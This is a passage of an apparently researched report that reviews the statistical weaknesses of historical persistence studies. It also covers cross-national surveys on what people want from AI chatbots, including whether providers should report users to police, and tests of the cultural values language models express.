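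| Folktales that punish tricksters and trust | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Unstable climate and the importance of tradition | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| Forced labour in colonial Peru and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | <0.001 | 0.58 |

The Inquisition is the closest example on the list to a secret police, but the outcome measured is income, not an attitude. That result is not significant with a second, more conservative method either.

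For the slave trade, Conley and Kelly also added separate terms for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria, so the change in the figure is not due only to the spatial correction. When they added just a simple geographical trend, the result held up well, with a placebo p-value of 0.003.

They stress that a statistically insignificant effect may still exist. The legacy of history may be as large as its proponents think or as small as most historians suspect, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Controlling for location can also remove part of a real effect, because the slave trade took more people from groups near the coast.

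### How persistence researchers replied

In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) answered an earlier version of this critique, which Kelly had published alone in 2019. Voth, a co-author of the pogrom study, objected that Kelly tested only the first and simplest regression in each paper. Later regressions usually compare places within the same district or province, which removes much of the spatial pattern. In a study of Protestantism and literacy in Prussia, for example, noise outperformed the real variable in 56 percent of simulations of the simplest regression, but in only 1 percent when the regression included the full set of controls.

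This was a good objection to the 2019 version. Conley and Kelly have since used the regression with the most controls in each table they tested, and the Prussian result still isn't significant (p = 0.12).

Voth also complained that Kelly tested only one of the pogrom study's five outcomes, the Nazi vote. The newer critique tests only that outcome too. For attacks on synagogues in 1938, Voth found that noise did better than the real variable only 2 percent of the time, even in the simplest regression. So 0.07 may understate the evidence in the pogrom study, though picking the strongest of the five outcomes would overstate it.

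The disagreement about the right correction is harder to settle. Voth considers it sufficient to use the standard one, which Timothy Conley devised in 1999 and Nunn and Wantchekon used. But in the 2024 simulations, a version of it still produced far too many false positives when spatial correlation was strong.

Researchers on both sides now take the problem seriously. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software for detecting and correcting such spurious results. According to *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), a review of the field, the usual practice is now to correct standard errors for spatial correlation directly.

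Voth worries more that researchers can try many combinations of past events and present outcomes and publish the ones that give significant results. With 20 historical variables and 20 outcomes, there are 400 possible regressions, and about 20 of them will be significant by chance. If all the data were as spatially correlated as in the simulation, about 150 would be. Voth points out that there are good reasons to expect witch-hunts to have had a lasting effect on attitudes to women, yet he knows of no paper that reports one, perhaps because researchers looked and found nothing.

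### Which designs are less exposed

A clever research design doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* examined 25 studies and found that those with credible strategies for identifying causes tended to do no better than simple regressions.

Comparing places on either side of a border within one country should help control for broad trends, since neighbours share them. But places on the same side still resemble each other. The study of forced labour in Peru compares districts across a colonial boundary, and its p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.19 in Conley and Kelly's test. They did not test the comparison of East German counties, which has the advantage of using many district borders. However, the number of informers there depended partly on 15 district offices, so the number of independent observations is probably closer to 15 than to the number of people interviewed.

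Studies of people who moved are better at separating the effects of inherited attitudes from those of present surroundings. Two people in the same African town may have ancestors from different regions, so a difference in their trust can't come from the town. Nunn and Wantchekon compared the effect of the slave trade on a person's ethnic group with its effect on the place where that person now lives. The ethnic group effect was at least twice as large, which suggests that most of the effect works through beliefs and norms that people carry with them. But the comparison still depends on differences among 185 ethnic groups with neighbouring homelands, so the 20,000 people in the study can't be treated as independent observations.

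Surveys that happened to be under way during a terrorist attack are largely free of the problem, because they compare dates instead of places.

### How values could pass from one generation to the next

The most obvious way for an attitude to persist is for parents to pass it to their children. In German data that Voth cites, parents' answers explain 7 to 11 percent of the variation in trust and willingness to take risks among their children, whose average age was 25. This is a correlation of about 0.3. If each generation kept 30 percent of a difference between two towns and nothing else sustained it, less than 3 percent would remain after three generations. For half of a difference to survive 600 years, or about 24 generations, each generation would have to pass on 97 percent of it. Survey answers are noisy, and children also learn from neighbours and grandparents, so the true figure could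 be well above 30 percent. But it is hard to see how parents alone could preserve an attitude for centuries.

Schools can strengthen what children learn at home. Voth describes research finding that Nazi schooling amplified existing anti-Semitism. Laws and institutions can also keep an attitude alive. In one model that Nunn and Wantchekon discuss, distrustful citizens vote for weaker institutions, which let people cheat, and the cheating gives the next generation a reason for distrust. When Nunn and Wantchekon adjusted for how trustworthy people thought their local government was, the effect of the slave trade on trust in that government fell by almost half. Some of the distrust may therefore be an accurate belief about a bad government, and better government could change it.

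Public memory can revive an attitude after a long gap. Voth gives the example of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies plundered in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century, these towns voted no further to the right than others. In 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support grew most in the towns that had been plundered. A regression of recent votes on the old attacks would seem to show 300 years of continuous hostility, when in fact politicians had revived the memory because it was useful to them. Something similar may have happened in Germany in 2013, when explanations of German anger over surveillance centred on the Stasi, even though surveys show little sign that East Germans were especially averse to it.

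Rituals can keep a memory available for this kind of use. Voigtländer and Voth report that the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. They also found that the link between medieval and modern anti-Semitism was weaker in trading cities and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, where many newcomers had no connection to the local past.

### Stable environments and vanished regimes

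Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, offer a more general account of when customs last. In their model, each generation chooses between two actions, one of which suits the current environment. The right choice pays *b* and the wrong one costs *b*. "Traditionalists" copy a random member of the previous generation for free. Everybody else pays a cost *c* to find out which action is right. With probability Δ, a shock occurs between generations and redraws the environment at random. If a fraction *x* of people are traditionalists, the average payoffs are

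$$\text{traditionalists: } \frac{b(1-x)(1-\Delta)}{1-x(1-\Delta)} \qquad \text{others: } b-c$$

Copying works less well as more people do it, because fewer people are left who have checked whether the custom still makes sense. The population settles where the two payoffs are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{c-b\Delta}{c(1-\Delta)}$$

Suppose that finding out which choice is right uses up half the benefit of making it. Then 89 percent of people are traditionalists if the chance of a shock is 10 percent per generation, but only 57 percent are if the chance is 30 percent.

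To test this, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate where people's ancestors lived varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People with ancestors from less stable climates say in the World Values Survey that tradition matters less to them. Among children of immigrants in the same American city, those with ancestors from less stable climates are less likely to marry within their group or to speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the US and Canada are also less likely to speak their group's language if their ancestors lived in less stable climates.

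The evidence has since weakened. The comparison across countries has a corrected p-value of 0.07 (see the table above). Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major inconsistencies between the paper's description of its individual-level regressions and its code, some of which remain after a published correction. When they changed the code to match the text, the relationship became "more nuanced".

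If the theory is right, values formed under a fallen regime can survive for a long time, but mainly where people had long been able to rely on tradition. The fall of a dictatorship changes the environment abruptly, and habits such as guarding one's speech among neighbours lose their use. In the model, if everybody had followed the old custom and no further shock occurs, a share *xⁿ* still follows it after *n* generations. After three generations that is 70 percent in the stable society above and 19 percent in the unstable one.

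Germany had an empire, two democracies and two dictatorships within a century, which would suggest habits from the Stasi years should fade fairly quickly. This inference is speculative because the study measured climate over 1,400 years, not political upheaval over 100. Upheaval also doesn't erase everything, since the children of East Germans have kept some of their parents' views on the welfare state.

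### From regions to nations

Even a solid finding about regions doesn't show that history explains differences between nations. Nunn and Wantchekon include a separate term for each country, which removes the effect of everything its people have in common. Their result means that Ghanaians from heavily raided groups are less trusting than other Ghanaians, but not that the slave trade made Ghana less trusting than Botswana.

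The relationship between countries can even run in the opposite direction from the relationship within them. In this invented example, two countries each have a lightly watched and a heavily watched county:

| | Informers per 1,000 people | Support for surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, lightly watched county | 1 | 60% |
| Country A, heavily watched county | 2 | 64% |
| Country B, lightly watched county | 4 | 44% |
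| Country B, heavily watched county | 5 | 48% |

Within each country, one more informer per 1,000 people is associated with 4 percentage points more support. But average support is 16 points lower in Country B than in Country A, even though B had more informers. If the effect within countries is causal and the same everywhere, support without any informers would have been 56 percent in A and 28 percent in B. The informers would then have narrowed the gap between the countries, and something else would have to explain it. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Conley and Kelly split the data from 27 persistence studies into three regions each and ran simplified regressions. In one study, the effect in every region had the opposite sign to the overall effect. In 18 of the 27, at least one region had the opposite sign.

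Generalising about a whole nation also hides where an effect is weak. The medieval past predicts much less about Germany's old trading cities than about its other towns. It also does little to explain how Germany differed from its neighbours, since England, France and Spain all expelled their Jews in the Middle Ages.

These effects are too small to amount to a national character. Two Africans from the same country may belong to ethnic groups whose slave exports differ by one standard deviation. If trust follows a bell curve, the effect of 0.16 standard deviations means that the person from the more heavily raided group will be less trusting in about 54.5 percent of such pairs, compared with 50 percent if the slave trade had made no difference.

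## Surveys of what people in different countries want from AI

A company that wanted its defaults to fit a country's values could ask people there how an AI system should behave, rather than infer their values from the country's history. In the few surveys of this kind, people in different countries give similar answers to most questions. They differ most over personal data and how humanlike an AI should be. But researchers do not seem to have surveyed people in several countries about whether chatbot providers should pass users' messages to the police, and the case of the man and his manager depends on that question.

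### Accuracy, safety and fairness in Germany and the US

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, report surveys of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans from March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important):

- Accuracy: the service gives accurate and reliable information.
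- Safety: measures stop it from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content.
- Reducing bias: it treats different groups of people fairly.
- Promoting social ideals: it encourages positive values and shows society as it could be.

| | US | Germany | Adjusted gap | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.26 | 1% |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.65 | 5% |
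| Promoting social ideals | 4.55 | 4.43 | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.1% |

The adjusted gap is the American average minus the German average, after accounting for AI use, politics, gender and other differences between respondents. The between-country share is calculated from the averages and standard deviations, with each country weighted equally.

Americans rated accuracy clearly highest, while Germans rated safety slightly above accuracy. Both rated social ideals lowest. Nationality matters most for accuracy. For safety, gender matters more than nationality. Women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men did, about twice the adjusted gap between the countries.

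AI use also predicts the answers, but it explains little of the difference between the countries. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI use is associated with 0.14 points more support for reducing bias. Americans scored only 0.48 points higher on that scale, which would account for about 0.07 of the 0.79-point gap in support. In both countries, people on the left cared more about accuracy, safety and bias. Political outlook predicted views on social ideals only in the US.

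Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think Americans live in a society more used to AI, so even those who rarely use it have formed expectations about it. Consistent with this, AI use makes little difference to Americans' answers but much more to Germans', and the gap between the countries narrows among heavy users. But with only two countries, many other differences could produce the same pattern. The study also recruited the Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and the Germans through a different panel company. If familiarity is the explanation, the gap may have shrunk since 2024.

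People's general values can be a poor guide to what they want from AI, as the result for free speech illustrates. In this survey, strong supporters of free speech rated measures that block harmful content as slightly more important than other respondents did, though they often dislike such measures on social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as the kind of speech that free speech protects.

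### What people ask for in their own words

Rating scales only cover features that the researchers thought of. For PRISM, a dataset of people's views on AI and their conversations with it, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts these answers by the values they express. It found that 49 percent of people asked for truthfulness. The next most common values were friendliness (23 percent), usefulness and politeness (22 percent each) and protecting people from danger (21 percent).

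People who ask for truthfulness don't all want the same thing. Some want to hear all sides and judge for themselves, some want the expert consensus with sources, and some want claims that are unpopular or that others find offensive. In one conversation from the dataset, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Nearly everybody would like the idea of a universal default of "tell the truth", but some would sometimes object to the answers it produced.

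People disagreed about other features. Of the 11 percent who mentioned guardrails (limits on what an AI will say), 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent rejected them. Of the 15 percent who mentioned humanlike behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent did not.

The finding most relevant to the question about the neighbour's unemployment benefit is that 18 percent objected to an AI that tries to influence its users. Many of them wanted it to leave decisions to the person. This is a reason for an AI to set out the considerations rather than recommend reporting the neighbour, although nobody asked these respondents about informing on neighbours.

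Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found some differences between regions:

- Respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty.
- Nordic respondents were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation, and those from Central and Eastern Europe 9 points more likely.
- Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness.

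These results are exploratory. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations of values and characteristics, so chance may explain some of the differences. Education mattered about as much as some of the regions. People with a graduate degree were 12 points more likely to ask for prudence and 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a German tradition of scepticism about machines as a possible reason for the first regional result, but are unsure how to interpret the others. All respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South. Classifying the answers took a lot of judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately.

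Only 2 percent asked for privacy. The rest may still care about it, because people writing 40 words without preparation leave out whatever they take for granted.

### Personal data and humanlike behaviour

When researchers ask about personal data directly, people have firm views. In October 2023 Meta held a forum with researchers at Stanford on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US read arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed them in small online groups over a weekend, and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after. The table shows the share of participants who supported some of these proposals afterwards.

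| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Do so with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
| Draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations, unless they conflict with human rights | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
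| Draw on them regardless of their human rights record | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |

People in all four countries want chatbots to tell users what happens to their conversations and to let them delete the record. They disagree more about online activity, where Brazil and Germany are 33 points apart, though differences between countries still account for only about 7 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was 37 points before the discussions and the German figure hardly changed, so the disagreement is not just a hasty first reaction.

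As with facial recognition, a history of dictatorship doesn't explain the ranking well, because people in Brazil and Spain, which both have one, were the most relaxed. The proposal concerns a company rather than the state, so German reluctance fits Whitman's account of privacy as dignity somewhat better. But Germans were also the most willing to let a chatbot respond to a user's emotional cues if the user knows about it (76 percent, compared with 61 percent of Americans), so they don't seem to object to personal conversations with a machine as such.

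The forum's results on national perspectives seem to support national defaults within limits set by human rights, but majorities in all four countries also wanted chatbots to draw on international organisations even if this conflicts with local or national perspectives. In Germany, 70 percent approved the first proposal and 63 percent the second, so at least 33 percent approved both. Participants did not have to choose between the two, so the results don't show which policy they would prefer when the two conflict. About 70 percent or more in every country also wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is, which is a form of deference to the user.

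Chang and colleagues weighted the samples to match each country's population, but fewer than one in ten of the people first interviewed took part in the forum. Those willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusual in ways that weighting for age, gender and education doesn't correct.

Cultures differ much more on what sort of thing an AI should be. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to choose between pairs of descriptions. Among Chinese respondents, 82 percent chose an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 44 percent of African Americans and 24 percent of European Americans. The shares choosing an AI that keeps a personal connection with people were 66, 36 and 21 percent, respectively.

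The difference between the Chinese and European American groups accounts for about 34 percent of the variation in their answers about feelings. That is far more than in any of the comparisons above, so a national default for warmth or personality would have better support than one for safety. But a choice between two options turns mild preferences into opposite answers, which may exaggerate the gap. A provider that set one default for the whole US would also miss the 20-point difference between the two American groups.

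### Whether providers should report users to the police

Most of the evidence on reporting comes from Canada, where a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made it a political issue in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the 18-year-old suspect seven months earlier, but had not alerted the police because the account did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence. In March, a survey of 4,005 Canadian adults asked whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. The results are in the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026):

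| | All | Men 18–34 | Men 55+ | Women 18–34 | Women 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if only potentially illegal | 32% | 17% | 43% | 25% | 46% |
| Yes, if illegal | 45% | 47% | 40% | 51% | 41% |
| No | 9% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Not sure | 15% | 21% | 10% | 19% | 11% |

Seventy-seven percent want some legal duty to report, but they disagree about how broad it should be. Older women are 29 percentage points more likely than young men to want the broad version. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Brazilians and Germans on the use of online activity, even though the older women and young men live under the same law and share the same national history.

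It's hard to tell what most of these people would want the company to do about the man who writes about his manager. Thinking about revenge is not a crime, so the 45 percent who want only illegal activity reported might want the company to stay silent. Or they might assume that anything resembling a threat is illegal. Somebody can also oppose a legal duty to report but still want the company to call the police when its staff are worried.

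Canadians answered the survey about a month after the shooting. If opinion reacts to a mass shooting as it does to a terrorist attack, support for reporting may have fallen since then.

*The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey in which 77 percent of respondents wanted these firms to have a duty to report suspected imminent violence and 10 percent opposed it. The respondents were subscribers to a Canadian business news site, so they don't represent the country. Fewer than 1 percent of them greatly trusted technology companies to protect their personal information. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), 79 percent of a representative sample of 1,454 Canadians also worried about privacy. Many people evidently want companies to report violent users even though they don't trust those companies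 with their data.

American evidence suggests more resistance, but it concerns other kinds of sharing. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US, 82 percent of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The survey also asked whether sharing a conversation was appropriate in cases that varied in seven details. Consent and anonymity affected the answers, but whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made no significant difference. A report to the police normally has neither the user's consent nor anonymity. But Tran and colleagues compared purposes such as research and advertising, and people may judge a report that could prevent a killing quite differently.

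Wording can also change which side seems to have the majority. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance poll results*, 62 percent thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data than to cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime, and 20 percent thought the opposite. That question was about companies in general, whereas the Canadian one followed a particular shooting and a decision not to call the police.

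Recent surveys in other countries do not cover the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes seven countries, among them China, India and South Africa, but it is about how governments should regulate AI. Angus Reid Forum USA's *The Social Dilemma* covers American views on banning social media for children, which are similar to Canadian views, but has no results on reporting.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that Canada is typical and that the between-country share for reporting is 5 percent, similar to the figures for military AI and for reducing bias. National support for some duty to report would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points (√(0.05 × 0.77 × 0.23)), and a country two standard deviations below Canada would still have a majority of 58 percent in favour. This guess could easily be wrong, because Canada had just had a shooting and the Chinese and American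 answers about feelings show that the share can be much higher than 5 percent.

A proper comparison would describe the same conversation to people in each country and vary the details. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) proposes conditions that could be varied: a human has reviewed the conversation, there is a serious risk to life or physical safety, the danger is imminent, and the target is identifiable. The man's manager is identifiable, but it's unclear whether she is in imminent danger. Respondents would also need to say how much they trust their police, because people who agree about the danger may disagree about whether the police would reduce or increase it.

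## Tests of the values AI models express

Researchers can measure which values a model expresses by giving it the surveys they give people. Models made in the US and in China both answer these more like Americans than like Chinese people. Telling a model which country somebody comes from usually moves its answers towards those of people in that country, but only a little way. So a provider that wanted national defaults couldn't get them just by telling the model where its users live. But survey answers are a weak guide to how a chatbot treats its users, and very few of the questions concern surveillance.

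### How researchers survey a model

One question in the World Values Survey is "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the US. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, put this question to three fairly small models. They told each model to answer as one of 63 kinds of person, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Models choose their words partly at random, so each model answered 100 times per persona. This gives a distribution of answers, which they compared with the answers of real people who fit the same description:

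$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

Here F(k) is the share of answers that are k or lower. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. Multiplying the distance by 9 gives the average number of points the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

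Of the American men in that group, 37 percent answered 10. The Polish model Bielik answered 5 in 90 percent of its attempts. The distance between the two distributions was 0.365, or about 3.3 points per answer.

A low distance doesn't show that a model understands a country. A model that answered 1 every time it played a Chinese person would get about 0.20, since (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.2. Bielik and Google's Gemma got 0.17 and 0.20 for Chinese personas, their best results for any of the three countries, so they did about as well as a model that assumed no Chinese person cares about God at all. (The paper also describes Gemma as answering about 7 for nearly every persona. That can't be right for the Chinese ones, because it would put the distance at 0.47 or more.)

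### Where current models stand

In 2023 and 2024, teams led by Durmus, Atari and Tao compared the models of the time with international surveys and found that the models leaned Western. Atari's team has since repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and according to IT Brief Australia the results hardly changed.

In mid-2026 The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that most models fell in the same corner of the cultural map as Western liberal democracies, but were generally more secular than people in those countries and put more weight on personal freedom. Calling the models' values "Western" is therefore slightly misleading, because a default based on these answers wouldn't match the average Swede or American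 either. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was an exception. Its answers strongly favoured personal freedom but were much more traditional.

Text from a particular time and place can clearly shape a model's answers. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers treated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in being a citizen of Great Britain, and were tougher on law and order than those of any leading model. Developers' choices also matter. Asked whether people who become very rich usually deserve it, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and the Chinese model DeepSeek disagreed.

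Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese models express Chinese values in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. One reason to expect this is that the Chinese government requires the models to embed socialist values. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 items from the World Values Survey that ask whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They adjusted each model's and each person's answers for a general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured how similar the model's pattern of answers was to the person's, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns.

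On the 19 survey items, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in the respondents' own language, or telling the model that it was a national of their country, each raised similarity by only about 0.04. These results should be read with some caution because five of the 20 models refused to answer some items and were left out of the main comparison on this survey, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

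The lean is spread across several issues. The four items that contributed most were homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits, and leaving out any one of them would reduce the gap by only 6 to 10 percent. The item on benefits is relevant to the user who suspects his neighbour of working while drawing unemployment benefit. Chinese respondents found such claims more justifiable than American respondents and the models did. But somebody can disapprove of both benefit fraud and informing on neighbours, so we can't infer from this what the models would advise him.

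Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a written set of principles for how it should behave. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude 55 items from the World Values Survey, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. Without a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), Claude refused more often, but the values in its answers didn't change. The smaller Claude Haiku showed the same pattern of values. Pourdavood concludes that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training data may entrench that culture's biases instead of correcting them.

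That may be true, but testing it would require a version of Claude trained without the constitution. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models lean towards American answers without Anthropic's constitution, so a model can develop that lean without one. They suspect several other causes: about half of the text on the internet is in English, developers everywhere train models to be harmless in a broadly liberal sense, and some Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models.

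### Telling a model which country it is dealing with

The cheapest way to localise a model is country prompting, which means naming a country in the prompt, as Abels and colleagues did. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much depends on the way one mentions the country. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic and Jordan or Spanish and Mexico. Each question came in four versions:

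- in the local language, without mentioning the country
- after the sentence "I am from Jordan"
- with an instruction to answer as if the model were from Jordan
- with a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer

They then measured how far each answer was from the distribution of human answers, and compared this with the distance for the model's ordinary answer in English. The table shows the share of that original distance each version removed. Negative figures mean the model's answers moved further from those of the country's people.

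| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| User's country | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Answer as someone from there | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Predict someone's answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages make the models look worse than they are. Each model gave only one answer per question, country and version, and a single answer can't match a population whose answers are divided. If 60 percent of a country answer yes and 40 percent answer no, a model that says yes is still at a distance of 0.4. Switching from no to yes reduces the distance by only a third, from 0.6. GPT-5.4's average distance when predicting was 0.27, which may not be far from the best that a single answer could achieve.

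The differences between the rows are more informative. GPT-5.4 evidently has information about these countries that it uses when asked for a prediction but mostly not when a user mentions being from one of them. A provider could use this information by asking the model to predict the national answer and then act on it, but it is less clear whether the provider should. A Jordanian who says where he lives may want to know about Jordanian law rather than what most Jordanians think, so an answer that hardly changes may be a good one. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

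Country prompting also works worst on institutional trust and democracy, the topics that matter most here, while the gains were largest on religion. GPT-5.4's predictions exaggerated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese people report. The gains were also small for Great Britain, Canada and the US, and Qwen's predictions for all three were further from the human answers than its ordinary answers were. The models seem to capture the fact that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians, but they are much less reliable on subtler differences, which probably include those between European countries over whether to trust the police with data.

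Three models built for particular languages (Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi) predicted answers less well than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did, though all three are much smaller.

### Training a model on survey answers

A more thorough method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on the answers of the five groups it had matched worst, all of them American. They left out every question about religion so that Bielik couldn't learn the groups' answer to the question about God. The average distance for the five groups still fell by 17 percent.

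But Bielik now gave higher answers for Chinese people too, and the distance for Chinese personas rose by 50 percent on average. Its five worst groups had all been American before the training and were all older Chinese people afterwards. The same method failed with the smaller Chinese model Qwen3-4B, which moved further from four of the five Chinese groups it was supposed to match.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to make one model fit all countries. It is less of a problem for national defaults, because a provider can keep a separate fine-tuned version for each country, and it wouldn't matter if the American version misjudged Chinese people. The result also comes from only one question and three countries.

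Another problem, the loss of variety in answers, would affect national versions as well. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models' agreement with real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but their answers became far more uniform. Real people score 37.9 on a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries. The models scored 17.5 or more before the training and less than 11 after it. As a group, people chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while most of the fine-tuned models averaged fewer than 1.5.

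For example, the survey asks how much people trust those of another nationality. Of the real respondents, about 54 percent chose "trust somewhat", 27 percent "do not trust very much" and 15 percent "do not trust at all", which leaves about 4 percent for "trust completely". Nearly all of the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning confines a model to a narrow part of its internal representations. A simpler reason is that the usual scoring method favours uniform answers. It compares each of the model's answers with one real person's answer and gives partial credit for near misses. With four options, an answer one step away gets two thirds of a point and an answer two steps away gets one third. A model that answered at random in proportion to the true mix of opinions would score about 73 percent on this question, because its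 answer would often differ from the person's. A model that always said "trust somewhat" would score about 79 percent. A model that cannot tell what people think from their age, sex and education therefore scores best by giving everyone the same answer.

This doesn't fully explain the results, since "do not trust very much" scores only 74 percent. The fine-tuned models gave the most common human answer only 46 to 58 percent of the time, so they weren't simply defaulting to the majority's answer either.

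A national version that behaved like this would suit only some people in the country. Real respondents choose the most common answer to these questions only half of the time, so even a version that always gave that answer would not match their answers the other half of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger models or training methods that reward a realistic mix of answers, either of which might work better.

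### Country compared with other social differences

Since people within a country disagree so much, a model could fit some social groups much better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. It measures how closely each person's answers match each model's, then tests how well country and 15 other characteristics predict the match.

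The models' answers were closer to those of richer, better educated and less religious people. Of all social groups, Muslims had the poorest match. But the gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the gap between any two groups within any other characteristic, such as education. Adjusting for countries' social make-up hardly changed the gaps between countries. For most models, country alone explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in how closely the model's answers matched people's, at least as much as the 15 other characteristics combined. Country and those characteristics together explained 28 to 43 percent.

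These figures can be consistent with the between-country shares of around 5 percent in surveys of attitudes to military AI and similar topics, because averaging over many questions cancels out much of what is peculiar to individuals. Suppose that country accounts for 5 percent of the variation in answers to each of five questions, that countries differ in the same way on all five, and that the remaining variation in one question is unrelated to that in the others. Country then accounts for 21 percent of the variation in the average of the five (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/5)). So country can matter a good deal for people's overall fit with a model but explain little of the variation in their views on one issue, such as whether the police should see a conversation.

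The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. For most models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about basic personal values. They suggest that the broader set, which covers climate change, the European Union and gay rights, may partly capture a country's current politics and media. If so, some apparent differences in national values are differences in current debates, which are a poor basis for a default meant to reflect a country's history.

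### The language of the prompt

Many people localise a chatbot unintentionally by writing in their own language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects political neutrality across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. The researchers asked each model to write supportive, opposing and neutral texts about a position, then used software to place the neutral texts on a line between the two sides. If a model's neutral texts on immigration are closer to its supportive texts in one language than in another, what it presents as neutral differs between those languages.

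Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for 12 percent. But systematic variation was 12 percent of the total, so language accounted for about 7 percent of all variation. The direction of the shift depended on the topic, so no language was generally more conservative than another. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of their prompts, so some of the effect may come from particular words.

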